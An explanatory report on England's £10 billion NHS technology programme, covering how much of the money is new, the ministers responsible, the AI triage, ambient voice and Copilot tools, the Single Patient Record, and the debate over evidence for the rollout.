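# The £10 billion NHS technology programme and its AI rollout

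## Who announced the £10 billion, when, and how much of it is new

The £10 billion NHS technology programme is a three-year budget for technology, data and digital services in the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the money in the Spending Review of 11 June 2025. On 4 July 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service day to day, set out how it would use the money in an announcement that led with artificial intelligence (AI).

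The July 2026 announcement added no money. About £3.3 billion of the sum Reeves announced, roughly a third, is on top of what the NHS would spend over the same three years at its 2025-26 rate. That figure is an inference from the growth rate the Treasury gave in 2025, and it varies by several hundred million pounds depending on how one reads the Treasury's wording.

### The institutions and the technologies

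The NHS is the United Kingdom's publicly funded health service, free at the point of use. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services from their own budgets, so the programme covers only England. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, decides how much the English service gets. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) holds the budget, and its Secretary of State, usually called the Health Secretary, answers to Parliament for it. NHS England manages the service under DHSC, though the government is now merging it into the department. Hospitals and many other services belong to trusts, local NHS organisations that buy much of their own technology.

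The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets, also called revenue budgets, up to March 2029 and capital budgets up to March 2030. Revenue budgets cover costs such as wages and many software subscriptions, while capital budgets cover lasting assets such as buildings, equipment and computer systems.

The Department of Health and Social Care puts the technology programme's capital funding at over £4.4 billion and its revenue funding at more than £6 billion. Some £4.3 billion went from NHS capital budgets to cover in-year deficits between 2014-15 and 2018-19, according to the department's *10 Year Capital Plan for Health and Social Care* (2026), but the current government's fiscal rules forbid such transfers.

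The NHS App is the phone app patients use to order prescriptions, see test results and book appointments. Its new AI triage tool asks patients questions, adapting them to each patient's answers, then directs the patient to a service or passes the answers to clinicians. Ambient voice technology (AVT) is AI that records a consultation and drafts the transcript and the clinical note.

An electronic patient record (EPR) is a trust's main clinical record system. Trusts choose and buy these systems themselves. In July 2025, Clover reported in a technology newsletter of the Health Service Journal (HSJ), a trade title for NHS managers, that trusts had spent roughly £576 million with Oracle Cerner and £430 million with Epic since 2020. Both suppliers are American. The Single Patient Record is a planned national record that will combine a patient's information from all NHS providers. The Federated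 Data Platform, supplied by the American company Palantir, links operational data within and between NHS organisations.

### What the government promised in June 2025

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) states the commitment twice. The chapter on public services promises to invest "up to £10 billion in NHS technology and digital transformation by 2028-29", described as "an almost 50% increase from 2025-26". A footnote marks this as a DHSC estimate. The pages on DHSC's settlement repeat the figures and call the sum a "total investment".

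Each part of that wording limits the promise. "Up to" makes £10 billion a ceiling, so the government could spend less and still keep its promise. "By 2028-29" gives the final year of the spending but not the first. "Total" indicates that the £10 billion includes money the NHS was already going to spend on technology. Neither passage gives the technology budget for 2025-26, on which the percentage is based.

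In her *Spending Review 2025 speech* (2025) to the House of Commons, Reeves dropped the words "up to" from the £10 billion figure. She said that she was increasing the NHS technology budget "by almost 50%" and that "we are investing £10bn" to bring an analogue health system into the digital age.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor announces record investment to rebuild National Health Service*, a news story of the same day, also made the sum less clear. It listed the technology money as "new investment" under the heading of a "record £29 billion investment". In the trade press, Digital Health's *Government to invest up to £10bn* (2025) likewise described the technology money as part of the £29 billion.

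The £29 billion is the increase in annual day-to-day NHS spending from 2023-24 to 2028-29, after inflation. The £10 billion is a total over several years, and more than £4 billion of it is capital, which is not day-to-day spending. The £10 billion therefore cannot simply be counted as part of the £29 billion. A reader who took the news story at face value would think the whole £10 billion was additional.

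The Treasury said the money would deliver a single patient record and begin to turn the NHS App into a "digital front door" to the health service, where patients could manage medicines, receive messages and get more direct access to services such as tests. HFMA's *2025 spending review summary* (2025), a briefing for NHS finance staff from the Healthcare Financial Management Association, adds a third use, the continued adoption of the Federated Data Platform, but does not list AI.

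In the Spending Review's opening chapter, the Treasury also committed to a "step change" in spending on digital technology and AI across public services, including the NHS, and gave shorter hospital waits as an example of what AI might achieve. It listed the single patient record under a heading about "harnessing the power of AI", although a shared record is mainly a database project. The Treasury did not name an AI tool for the NHS or set aside a sum for one.

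Reeves's speech also doesn't link the NHS technology money to AI. She announced £2 billion for the government's AI Action Plan, but that money came under the Science and Technology Secretary, and her passage on the NHS mentions the App but not AI. In June 2025, AI was a general ambition of the government, and the named uses of the NHS technology money were the NHS App and a patient record.

### From the 10 Year Health Plan to the July 2026 release

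On 3 July 2025, 22 days after the Spending Review, the government published its long-term plan for the English health service, the *10 Year Health Plan for England* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025). The plan's official web page lists three "shifts": hospital to community, analogue to digital, and sickness to prevention. The technology money falls under the second shift.

The plan came with no new technology fund of its own, and ministers cited money that Reeves had already allocated. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword to the plan, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025), that an extra £29 billion would pay for its reforms, service improvements and new technology. Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, pointed MPs to the same £29 billion a year and to the capital budget when he launched the plan, according to the department's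 *Oral statement to Parliament*.

On 8 July 2025 an MP submitted a parliamentary question asking what the digital transformation in the plan would cost the public purse. Karin Smyth, a health minister, replied ten days later in *Health Services* (Smyth, 2025). She gave no separate costing, but said the government had confirmed up to £10 billion through the Spending Review "in advance of" the plan's publication, and that this money would support the plan's delivery. She called it "a nearly 50% uplift on current investment, with a 3% real terms uplift overall". The 3% probably refers to NHS day-to-day spending as a whole rather than the technology budget, since it matches the Treasury's figure for annual growth in that spending.

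The plan did add a more definite role for AI. Digital Health's *What does the 10 year health plan mean for digital?* (2025) highlighted a promise to buy ambient voice tools in 2026 and 2027 through a national framework, which is a pre-agreed list of suppliers and terms from which trusts can order. Clover found AI in most sections of the plan. So AI became prominent in the programme through the health plan of July 2025, a few weeks after the Treasury had settled the money.

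A year later, in July 2026, NHS England's release *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* described the £10 billion as three-year funding "allocated by the government last year". This is a fair description of the money's origin, and it means the release announced nothing extra. Three years ending in 2028-29 must begin with 2026-27, a starting date the Treasury had left open, so the first year was already three months old. Like Reeves's speech, the release omits "up to" before the figure.

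DHSC's capital plan followed on 8 July 2026, with over £4.4 billion of capital and more than £6 billion of revenue. Together these make at least £10.4 billion, which is above the Treasury's ceiling. The most likely explanation is that the two sums cover different years. The department gave both "over the SR period", which runs to 2028-29 for revenue but to 2029-30 for capital. If the capital were spread evenly over four years, £3.3 billion of it would fall in the three years to 2028-29, and the three-year total would be about £9.3 billion. The plan does not break the spending down by year, so this is a guess, but it seems more likely than a hidden increase in the programme.

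NHS England then made the origin of the money less clear. On 18 August 2026 it published *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology*, a page on the benefits it expects from the programme. There it wrote that the government had announced the investment "as part of the government's 10 Year Health Plan" and confirmed it "at the Spending Review 2026".

The year is almost certainly a mistake. The Treasury now holds spending reviews every two years, and in June 2025 it scheduled the next one for 2027. NHS England's release from six weeks earlier dates the allocation to "last year", and the amount is the same £10 billion, so the page is not good evidence of a second settlement. The reference to the health plan is imprecise rather than wrong. The money does pay for much of what the plan contains, but Smyth's answer shows that the allocation came before the plan.

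### How much of the money is new

The Treasury did not give the 2025-26 budget, but its total and growth rate are enough to estimate it. Spending £10 billion over three years means an average of about £3.3 billion a year. If that average is 50% higher than the 2025-26 budget, that budget was about £2.2 billion (£3.3 billion divided by 1.5). Three more years at that level would have cost about £6.7 billion, so the increase is about £3.3 billion.

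Two independent figures support a base of that size. Digital Health reported that Reeves had pledged more than £2 billion for NHS technology in her October 2024 Budget, which set departments' spending for 2025-26. Clover, writing a month after the Spending Review, expected the health technology budget to rise from around £2 billion to around £3 billion a year for three years. On those round numbers, the total is £9 billion, of which £3 billion is new. That total is compatible with a promise of "up to" £10 billion.

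The main uncertainty in the calculation above is the meaning of "an almost 50% increase from 2025-26". The calculation assumes that the phrase describes the programme's average year, but it could equally describe the last year, with spending rising to that level in steps. That second reading implies higher spending in 2025-26 and therefore less new money. The increase would also be slightly smaller if "almost 50%" meant 45%.

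| Reading of the figures | Implied 2025-26 budget | Three years at that rate | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average year is 50% above 2025-26 | £2.2bn | £6.7bn | £3.3bn |
| Average year is 45% above 2025-26 | £2.3bn | £6.9bn | £3.1bn |
| Spending rises in equal steps to 50% above 2025-26 in the last year | £2.5bn | £7.5bn | £2.5bn |
| Clover's round numbers (£2bn a year to £3bn, total £9bn) | £2bn | £6bn | £3bn |

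The first reading has better support. It is closer to both outside figures, and Clover, who follows these budgets professionally, also took the rise to apply to all three years. But £2.5 billion is a reasonable lower estimate, and in every row, about two-thirds or more of the money continues existing NHS spending.

Inflation further reduces how much of the £10 billion is new. These are cash sums, and £2.2 billion buys less in 2028-29 than in 2025-26. If prices rise by about 2% a year, keeping the technology budget level in real terms would cost about £6.9 billion over the three years, which leaves about £3.1 billion of real growth on the first reading.

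The ceiling matters more than either adjustment. Existing spending is the starting point, so any shortfall against £10 billion comes entirely out of the increase. With a base of £2.2 billion a year, if the NHS spends £9 billion, 10% less than the full amount, the new money falls by almost a third, from £3.3 billion to £2.3 billion.

The £10 billion is small relative to the health budget. The Treasury plans to give DHSC £225.0 billion in 2026-27, £234.9 billion in 2027-28 and £246.7 billion in 2028-29. The programme is 1.4% of that total of about £707 billion, and the new money is roughly 0.5%. Digital Health compared the £10 billion with an analysis that the Health Foundation, a charity, commissioned and published in May 2025, which estimated that digitising health and care services would cost £21 billion over five years. That is £4.2 billion a year, compared with the programme's £3.3 billion,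 though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the estimate also covers social care.

Still, the increase for NHS technology is substantial, and much larger than for health spending overall. The same Spending Review held DHSC's total capital budget flat in real terms between 2025-26 and 2029-30 and raised NHS day-to-day spending by 3% a year.

### Why it is not a £10 billion AI rollout

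A hurried reader of the July 2026 release or its coverage could think that the NHS is about to spend £10 billion on AI. NHS England's headline and first two paragraphs were about AI, and the £10 billion came in the third. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) and *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane, 2026) also link AI to the £10 billion. Both are strictly accurate, since Stan refers to a "tech overhaul" and Aldane describes the AI as "part of" a £10 billion programme.

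The £10 billion is the budget for a portfolio of programmes, and AI tools are only some of what they pay for. The release also lists the Single Patient Record, an online hospital service, follow-up requests through the App, rehabilitation tools for heart and lung patients, and stronger cyber security. NHS England's August page has seven programme lines, including one for cyber security and another that includes Microsoft software and corporate IT. None of the seven is specifically an AI programme, but several include AI.

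In July 2025, HSJ asked Sir Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, about his priorities for the new technology money. He put the NHS App first, then making electronic patient records work better, partly by improving basic infrastructure. He gave the example of his former trust in Newcastle, which had one of the best record systems on the market but lacked the infrastructure to support it. Much of the £10 billion has to go on such basics, including networks and hardware, before an AI tool can be of any use on a ward, and the NHS would need to pay for them even if it had no plans to use AI.

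NHS England's emphasis on the triage and note-taking tools encourages people to judge a £10 billion budget by the performance of two products, or to think that ministers have committed £10 billion to those two products alone. No minister has made that commitment. There is a case for leading a press release with the tools, though, because patients and staff will notice them long before they notice a data standard.

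### Who was in charge at each step

The ministers changed more than the money did. Between June 2025 and October 2026 the programme passed through two Chancellors and three Health Secretaries.

| Date | Step | Chancellor | Health Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Spending Review commits up to £10 billion | Rachel Reeves | Wes Streeting |
| 3 July 2025 | Government publishes the 10 Year Health Plan | Rachel Reeves | Wes Streeting |
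| 4 July 2026 | NHS England sets out the use of the money | Rachel Reeves | James Murray |
| 18 August 2026 | NHS England publishes the breakdown of benefits | John Healey | Yvette Cooper |
| 28 October 2026 | Budget | John Healey | Yvette Cooper |

James Murray took over from Streeting in May 2026. Murray's *Health and Social Care Secretary speech at NHS ConfedExpo 2026* (2026) shows that he was in post by 11 June, when he gave the keynote at a large annual conference of NHS leaders. In the July release, issued sixteen days before he left the job, he took personal credit for the choice of projects, describing them as "the technological innovations I've chosen to prioritise".

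The cause was a change of prime minister. Starmer resigned on 20 July 2026 and Andy Burnham, the new Labour leader, formed a government the same day, according to Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) confirms that Healey became Chancellor and Cooper Health Secretary that day, and that Reeves left the government. Marshall (2026) reported in *Yvette Cooper named health secretary* that Cooper moved from the Foreign Office to replace Murray.

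The Chancellor who allocated the money and the Health Secretary who endorsed the list of projects lost their posts on the same day, a little over two weeks after NHS England published the list. There was more continuity among officials. Mackey was running NHS England when the health plan came out in 2025 and still was when the rollout began.

In his Budget of 28 October 2026, Healey announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin" (Pye, 2026, *Budget 2026*). He linked the review to a "digital overhaul" of government meant to reduce spending, and announced £140 million for British AI firms whose technology the NHS will use.

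His position also gives him a say over the £10 billion. When the Treasury set the budgets in June 2025, it said it would review those for 2028-29 and 2029-30 at the next spending review, in 2027. A later Chancellor can therefore reopen Reeves's plan for the programme's last year, which is also the year with the largest budget if spending rises each year.

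## What the AI rollout contains and how it fits the government's plans for the NHS

NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, covers three AI tools: the triage tool in the NHS App, ambient voice technology (AVT) for clinicians, and Microsoft Copilot, an assistant for office work. NHS England had already announced Copilot in June 2026, and AVT and AI-assisted triage were both in its *Medium Term Planning Framework*, the October 2025 instructions to local NHS bodies for the following three years. The July announcement mostly added dates, numbers and the names of trusts.

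Three days later, peers questioned two people responsible for the programme. Preet Kaur Gill had been a health minister for seven weeks, and Rob Thompson was chief digital, data and technology officer for both DHSC and NHS England. Their evidence is in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), an uncorrected transcript.

Thompson said AI can get into the NHS in three ways. His team can roll out a tool centrally, spread a local success nationally, or set guidelines and let local organisations choose a product. He gave triage as an example of spreading a local success and AVT as an example of local choice. He did not classify Copilot, but a single national agreement with Microsoft looks like a central rollout.

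### The AI triage tool

The triage tool can direct a patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care. It can instead pass the patient's answers to clinicians, who use them to decide how urgent the case is. Patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways.

A clinician makes the decision when the tool sends them the patient's answers, but NHS England's description doesn't mention a clinician being involved when the tool directs someone to a pharmacy or to self-care. Thompson told the committee that the NHS uses AI to support decisions and that he had seen no evidence of it taking decisions away from clinicians. That is harder to say of a tool that can end a patient's enquiry with self-care advice. He accepted that triage products need some oversight from the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, but both he and the MHRA treat AVT as an administrative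 tool that needs much less.

GPs serving 23,000 patients in Sussex first bought the tool locally. NHS England supported a trial there and reported shorter phone queues afterwards. The next stage is due to cover about 200,000 patients in London by July 2027. NHS England says the tool will be available to all NHS App users by April 2028.

The London stage is small for a national test, since its 200,000 people are about 0.5% of the 41 million who Thompson said use the App. The timetable leaves roughly nine months to reach the rest. But Thompson also said he expects to "move into a national rollout" in April 2028. If the rollout only starts then, many patients will get the tool later than the release implies. In 2027, the Treasury will review the budget for the financial year that begins in April 2028.

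Access to the tool also depends on GP practices' computer systems. Thompson told peers that patients' experience of the App varies across the country because some GP systems connect to it well and others don't. The triage tool is of limited use if a practice cannot easily receive patients' answers.

### Ambient voice technology

AVT transcribes the conversation as it happens and picks out the main points for the note. Thompson said the most important benefit, ahead of speed, was that doctors can pay more attention because they no longer have to listen, diagnose and type at the same time. He also called it "not a particularly sophisticated application of AI", which is probably part of its appeal to a health service new to the technology.

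The national rollout starts with hospital appointments that need no overnight stay. Gill said the aim was to learn what works there before going further. Tens of thousands of staff at four trusts in south-west London (St George's, Epsom and St Helier, Croydon, and Kingston and Richmond) are due to get the technology. Alder Hey Children's and Manchester University trusts are expanding their schemes to more than 3,000 clinicians. NHS England gave no national total or finishing date, and the October 2025 instruction was only to deploy AVT "at pace".

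Trusts choose their own supplier, but NHS England wants to narrow the choice. In Digital Health News' *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*, Thompson said that AVT works in hospitals when it is well integrated with the electronic patient record (EPR), and that guidance would probably advise against standalone products. Staff using a standalone product still have trouble moving the note into the EPR.

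AVT therefore works well only if a trust already has a good record system, and some trusts don't. In a Commons exchange of 14 July 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces from Hansard, the MP Andrew Pakes said that patients in Peterborough could miss out on some of the programme's benefits because of poor IT at his local trust, North West Anglia. James Murray, then Health Secretary, replied that the government had agreed plans to replace the trust's EPR. It would make little sense for the trust to integrate AVT with its current system before that happens.

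Baroness Willis of Summertown, a member of the Lords committee, said the policy of local choice filled her "with dread". She was concerned that new technology takes hold near universities and research hospitals and reaches poorer areas last. Thompson answered that capable trusts such as Manchester could proceed by themselves, while others would get money, expertise and help changing how staff work, though he gave no figure for that support.

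### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office software that drafts documents, summarises meetings and analyses data. Microsoft (2026) announced on 7 June that NHS England would provide it to 505,000 clinicians and support staff, after a trial with 30,000.

Staff are expected to use Copilot mostly for paperwork away from the consulting room. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* describes ward clerks using it for discharges, rotas and bed management, medical secretaries for letters and minutes, and managers for board papers. Clinicians can also use it to draft letters, which is its main overlap with ambient voice technology (AVT).

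The agreement also includes Copilot Studio, which lets staff build "agents", programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Potter (2026) reported in *NHS Deploys Microsoft AI to Cut Administrative Burden* that NHS England would build some agents centrally and that trusts could make their own, for example to handle helpdesk queries, complaints or freedom of information requests. Agent 365, another Microsoft product, is meant to keep these agents within each organisation's rules. The July release did not mention agents, though they could change administrative jobs more than a drafting assistant does.

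The published dates for Copilot are not quite consistent. NHS England expected the rollout to reach more than 500,000 staff by October 2026, with trusts typically starting at around 2,000 licences each. Potter described a 12-month plan to bring staff on board, with a target of 200,000 users in the first six months, which end in early December 2026. October was probably the date for handing out licences, and training takes longer. If so, the number of staff using Copilot will reach 500,000 well after October.

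### The parts of the package that are not AI

Most of the other items in the July release had no dates. The dates in this table come from the October 2025 planning framework and the 10 Year Health Plan.

| Element | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Online | Online appointments with specialists anywhere in England | From 2027 |
| Single Patient Record | One record that combines information from all NHS providers | Patients see it in the App from 2028, if Parliament passes the necessary law |
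| Follow-up requests in the App | Patients ask for a follow-up after treatment when they need one | All providers by the end of 2028-29 |
| Digital rehabilitation tools | Exercise and rehabilitation for common lung and heart conditions | None given |
| Tools for managing urgent and planned care | Help staff manage patients' care more effectively | None given |
| Cyber security | Protection for patient data and NHS systems | None given |

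The rehabilitation tools resemble an early part of the HealthStore, a catalogue of approved health apps that the government promised in the 10 Year Health Plan. The NHS would buy the first apps once for the whole country and pay for them centrally, much as it does with medicines.

NHS England did not name the tools for managing urgent and planned care. They probably include parts of the Federated Data Platform, which the planning framework requires all acute, community and mental health providers to use by 2028-29. Gill told peers that she and Thompson would write to trusts to name three of the platform's tools that trusts must use, and that she was willing to go further in making technology compulsory.

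### One patient's route through the system

An invented patient, Derek, shows how the parts depend on each other. He is 63, lives in Norfolk and has started getting up four times a night to urinate.

Derek describes his symptoms in the NHS App and answers the triage tool's questions about pain, blood and fever. The tool classes his case as needing a non-urgent GP appointment and sends his answers to the practice. In July 2026 this was possible only where the trial had taken place, in Sussex, and was planned for 2028 in Norfolk, where Derek lives.

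His GP examines him, orders a blood test and refers him to NHS Online, the planned online hospital. GPs can already refer patients electronically to ordinary hospitals, and Derek can see test results in the App if his practice's system supports it. Patients will reach NHS Online by referral after a GP appointment, according to the planning framework, so the triage tool won't be able to send Derek straight to a specialist.

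A urologist in Leeds then sees Derek by video. AVT records the conversation and drafts a note, which she corrects and approves. Some trusts already use AVT, but NHS England has not said that NHS Online will, so its use here is an assumption. The urologist has never met Derek and works for a different organisation from the one that treated him before, so she depends on the records she can open.

Those records are the weakest part of the system today. According to NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default*, 93% of trusts have an electronic patient record, but only 30% have fully integrated data flows in both directions. Almost all providers can already view information from other local organisations through a shared care record. The urologist's note would go into her own organisation's system, and Derek's GP might well receive it as a letter. With a Single Patient Record, both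 doctors would see the same history. Gill told peers in July 2026 that "we have not yet built the single patient record" and that work on its design was just starting.

Derek begins treatment, and when his symptoms return six months later, he asks for a follow-up through the App. Some patients can already request a follow-up when they need one, but providers will not all have to offer this digitally until 2029.

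Copilot plays no direct part in Derek's care, though a secretary might use it to tidy a letter. It needs only Microsoft's software, which is one reason NHS England could promise it to half a million people within months. AVT needs a good record system inside one trust, and triage needs the App and the GP's system. All three can start without the Single Patient Record, but NHS Online needs shared information from the first day because its specialists treat patients from anywhere in England. NHS Online is due to open in 2027, and patients will not see the new record until 2028 at the earliest, so the online hospital will probably rely on existing links for at least its first year.

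### The Health Bill and control of the record

The Single Patient Record also needs a change in the law. The 10 Year Health Plan promised to legally require every health and care provider to make the information it records about a patient available to that patient, and to give patients access to their record by default. Maternity care would get the record first, once the law was in place. Murray told MPs on 14 July 2026 that the government was introducing the record through the Health Bill, which was then going through Parliament.

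Under data protection law, each GP practice is the "data controller" for its patients' records, which makes it legally responsible for how others use them. Several witnesses had told the Lords committee that this was a major barrier to sharing data. Gill said GPs would remain controllers and would have to give permission for their data to enter the Single Patient Record. Thompson said that the national body would also become a controller once it brought the data in, and that some GPs were probably unsure what this meant for them. He called it "one of my key things to fix".

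The Bill also covers secondary uses of the record, meaning uses other than a patient's own care, such as research. Thompson said that if Parliament accepted those provisions, the matter would be settled in legislation. A delay in Parliament would hold back the shared record but not the three AI tools (the triage tool, AVT and Copilot), which don't depend on the Bill.

### The 10 Year Health Plan and its AI ambition

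The rollout is part of the plan's shift from analogue to digital. The plan's main promise to patients is that by 2028 the NHS App will be "a full front door to the entire NHS". The plan divides the App into about a dozen named tools. Patients would use My Choices to compare providers, My Specialist to refer themselves to some services, My Consult for remote appointments and My Medicines for prescriptions. Other tools cover vaccines, long-term conditions, and care for children or relatives.

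My NHS GP matters most for the AI rollout. The department said it would offer advice at any hour by taking a patient's description of symptoms, asking follow-up questions and suggesting the right service. The triage tool of July 2026 does much the same, so it is best understood as the first working version of My NHS GP. The original promise was somewhat larger, since My NHS GP would also help patients book a consultation.

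The department promised staff a single sign-on for NHS software, AI note-taking and a record that summarises a patient's history. It also committed to making every hospital "fully AI-enabled" within the plan's ten years and to revising training courses over three years so that clinicians learn to work with AI. It promised to make wearable devices a standard part of preventive and long-term care by 2035.

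These promises are meant to help make the NHS "the most AI-enabled care system in the world". The department did not say how it would measure this or which countries it would compare England with. Without a measure, nobody will be able to say whether the NHS has achieved it. Thompson told peers that the health system was "in the foothills of using AI" and that there were no specific performance indicators for innovation, although he agreed they would be a good idea.

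### The productivity target and the planning framework

The government's plan set a target of 2% productivity growth a year for three years. Productivity is roughly the amount of care the NHS provides for the money and staff it uses. Meeting the target would mean about 6% more care from the same resources by the end of the three years. The framework describes 2% as a minimum and says the Spending Review settlement "locks in" the requirement, so the NHS needs the improvement to stay within its budget.

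Hospital productivity was already growing faster than that before the AI rollout. The framework puts productivity growth in acute hospitals at 2.7% in 2024-25 and 2.4% in the first quarter of 2025-26, though productivity remained below its level before the Covid-19 pandemic. Part of this growth was recovery from a low point, and such gains usually become harder to repeat. NHS England wants the next gains to come from basics, such as shorter hospital stays and better use of operating theatres, as well as from technology, so AI is one of several ways to keep up a rate the NHS has already reached.

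The planning framework sets out what local managers must do to deliver the plan's promises. By the end of 2028-29, providers must make at least 95% of appointments available through the App after appropriate triage. They must also move towards a single way into the NHS that uses AI-assisted triage and includes telephone and in-person routes. Every trust must have an EPR "as soon as possible". The King's Fund, in *Our response to the government's announcement of investment in NHS technology*, credited the July announcement with setting out more clearly how technology can support the health plan. Most of the obligations on trust managers, though, had been in place since October.

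### AI for diagnosis

The AI that reads medical images has its own programme, the AI Diagnostic Fund, and was not part of the July release. The fund is one of the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of projects for using AI in public services. In June 2026, the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* announced £20 million to extend AI for chest X-rays from half of England's trusts to all of them by 2029. The software gives radiologists a second check and is meant to speed up lung cancer diagnosis.

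The government also announced £8.1 million to test six other AI and digital technologies at 12 trusts and one GP partnership in England and Scotland. Some analyse scans and heart traces, one group offers digital therapy, and others pick out urgent cases. They cover conditions including heart failure, stroke and lung infections.

Radiologists may well be working faster with the X-ray software, but the government's figures don't establish by how much. The government said radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". This compares an average with the slowest cases, so it doesn't show that the usual wait has halved. Gill told peers that the earlier figure was six days. She also counted about 3.2 million X-rays and 80,000 CT scans, fewer than the "over 4 million patients" in the June announcement.

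Lord Winston, a doctor on the committee, told Gill that most radiologists were "crying out for more access to AI" and that the health service supported it poorly. The £20 million for X-ray software equals 0.2% of the £10 billion technology programme.

### What "around half of the commitments" means

NHS England said in July that the improvements would "deliver around half of the commitments" in the 10 Year Health Plan. Six weeks later, a footnote to its August page on benefits explained that, of all the commitments in the plan, "around half refer to technology, digital and data systems". The figure is therefore a share of the number of commitments, not of the plan's benefits or the work involved.

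The figure is a count of commitments by subject. Single sign-on for staff counts as one and so, presumably, does a national patient record, although the record is far harder to build and matters far more to patients. The footnote does not list the commitments, so outsiders cannot check the count. The two statements also differ, because a commitment can refer to technology without the programme delivering it. The July wording holds only if every one of those commitments succeeds.

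A similar number had appeared in March 2026 as a forecast of output. Digital Health News' *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* described an unpublished delivery plan, which the research firm Future Health Intelligence had seen. In it, officials expected digital investment to deliver 49% of the health plan's productivity targets between 2026 and 2030. If that share is applied to the 2% target, technology would have to raise NHS productivity by about one percentage point every year.

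The productivity forecast is by far the bolder of the two. NHS England has promised to publish monthly productivity figures for each trust, which will show whether the NHS is reaching 2%. But it will be difficult to separate the effect of AI and other technology from that of shorter stays or busier operating theatres.

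## Three views of the programme

Most people in this debate accept that the NHS should use AI, but they disagree, mainly about what should come first. Ministers and NHS England want to spread the tools now and measure the results as they do so. The BMJ, a leading medical journal, calls for stronger evidence before the NHS spends on this scale. Others, including analysts, suppliers and think tanks, want the NHS to fix its basic IT and give staff time to change before it adds new tools. The groups overlap, and some of the harshest critics of NHS technology are the people who run it.

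### Ministers and NHS England: spread the tools now

James Murray, then Health Secretary, said he was "certain" the technologies would get patients to the right care faster, free clinicians from paperwork and help bring down waiting times. He also expected them to give "the biggest bang for our buck". Sir Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, said the organisation wanted to introduce AVT quickly because it gave clinicians up to 25% more time for patients.

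In the same July 2026 release, NHS England reported a trial result for each of the three AI tools, including shorter phone queues in Sussex and less paperwork for Copilot users. Ragu Rajan, a GP at the Sussex practice, said the triage tool had not replaced doctors' judgement but had "given us back the time to use it". According to Digital Health News, the unpublished delivery plan of March 2026 had already made AVT a "no regrets" priority, on the grounds that the technology was mature and the productivity case proven.

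Neither Murray nor Mackey said how a delay would harm patients, but the case for the triage tool implies that it would. NHS England had argued earlier in 2026 that general practice needed the tool because the "money isn't there" to meet demand in other ways, according to *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* in Pulse, a magazine for GPs. If that is right, patients will stay in the existing phone queue while they wait for a better-tested tool. A GP who commented under the article disagreed, writing that the money is there and NHS England "is choosing to spend it differently".

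Officials also say they will check the benefits during the programme. Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, told Digital Health News that the task was to turn the technology's potential into change that is "implemented safely, measured rigorously". Some of this work has begun. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rapid evaluation of AI triage by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. On 18 August 2026, NHS England raised its estimate of the programme's total benefits from £41 billion to £43 billion, and said that it routinely updates the estimate as new evidence arrives.

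Measuring during delivery is reasonable if the results can still change what happens. The triage tool's timetable allows some time for that, since most patients will not get it before 2028. But NHS England did not say in the July release what result would make it pause or withdraw a tool. Withdrawal also becomes expensive once trusts have signed contracts and retrained staff.

### The BMJ: test AI as the NHS tests medicines

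In a 2026 editorial, *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, the BMJ accepts that AI may be useful, but argues that a government committing this much public money should make its decisions openly and base them on evidence. It points out that the country already has a system for doing this with medicines.

The first part is regulatory approval, for which a company must show the MHRA that a drug is safe and works. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then judges whether the health gain justifies the cost, because money the NHS spends on one treatment is not available for another. The NHS also expects evidence from randomised trials before it adopts a medicine widely. Researchers in these trials decide by chance who gets the treatment, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment rather than to who received it. Finally,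 the system keeps private interests clearly separate from public ones.

Digital products face much weaker standards than medicines. GMJ News' *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026), a summary by the Georgian Medical Journal's news service, describes the result as an accountability gap and calls for independent assessment like that for medicines. It also wrongly treats the whole £10 billion as an AI investment.

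The Sussex trial shows why The BMJ's argument is strong. Phone queues may get shorter after a practice introduces a triage tool because the tool reduced the work, because patients moved to online forms that staff still have to read, or because the practice hired another receptionist. Pulse pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had moved online or whether the practice's total workload had fallen. In a randomised trial, researchers could give the tool to some practices and not others, then compare appointments, A&E visits and serious illnesses missed.

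Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson examined nine claims from the July release in *Miracles happen*, an article in their medical evidence newsletter, Trust the Evidence. They reported that NHS England gave no link or reference for any of the nine. The best support they found was for AVT, and it was a service evaluation led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, not a large randomised trial showing shorter waits or healthier patients. They found no public modelling behind the £41 billion. The newsletter is openly sarcastic, and its suggestion that NHS England wants to "ram the AI agenda down our throats" is speculation, but anyone can check its complaint about missing references.

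Wilcock called for rigour in identifying the benefits, failures and risks of NHS technology before the current AI tools existed, when apps and online consultations were new. The call appeared in *The digitalisation of NHS patient care should be medically tested*, an opinion piece on The BMJ's website.

Supporters of the rollout can reply that software differs from a drug because its supplier may update it several times before a trial's results are in. The risks differ too, since a clinician can correct a bad AVT note before signing it. These arguments are stronger for AVT than for triage, because there may be nobody to correct the mistake if the App wrongly sends a patient to a pharmacy.

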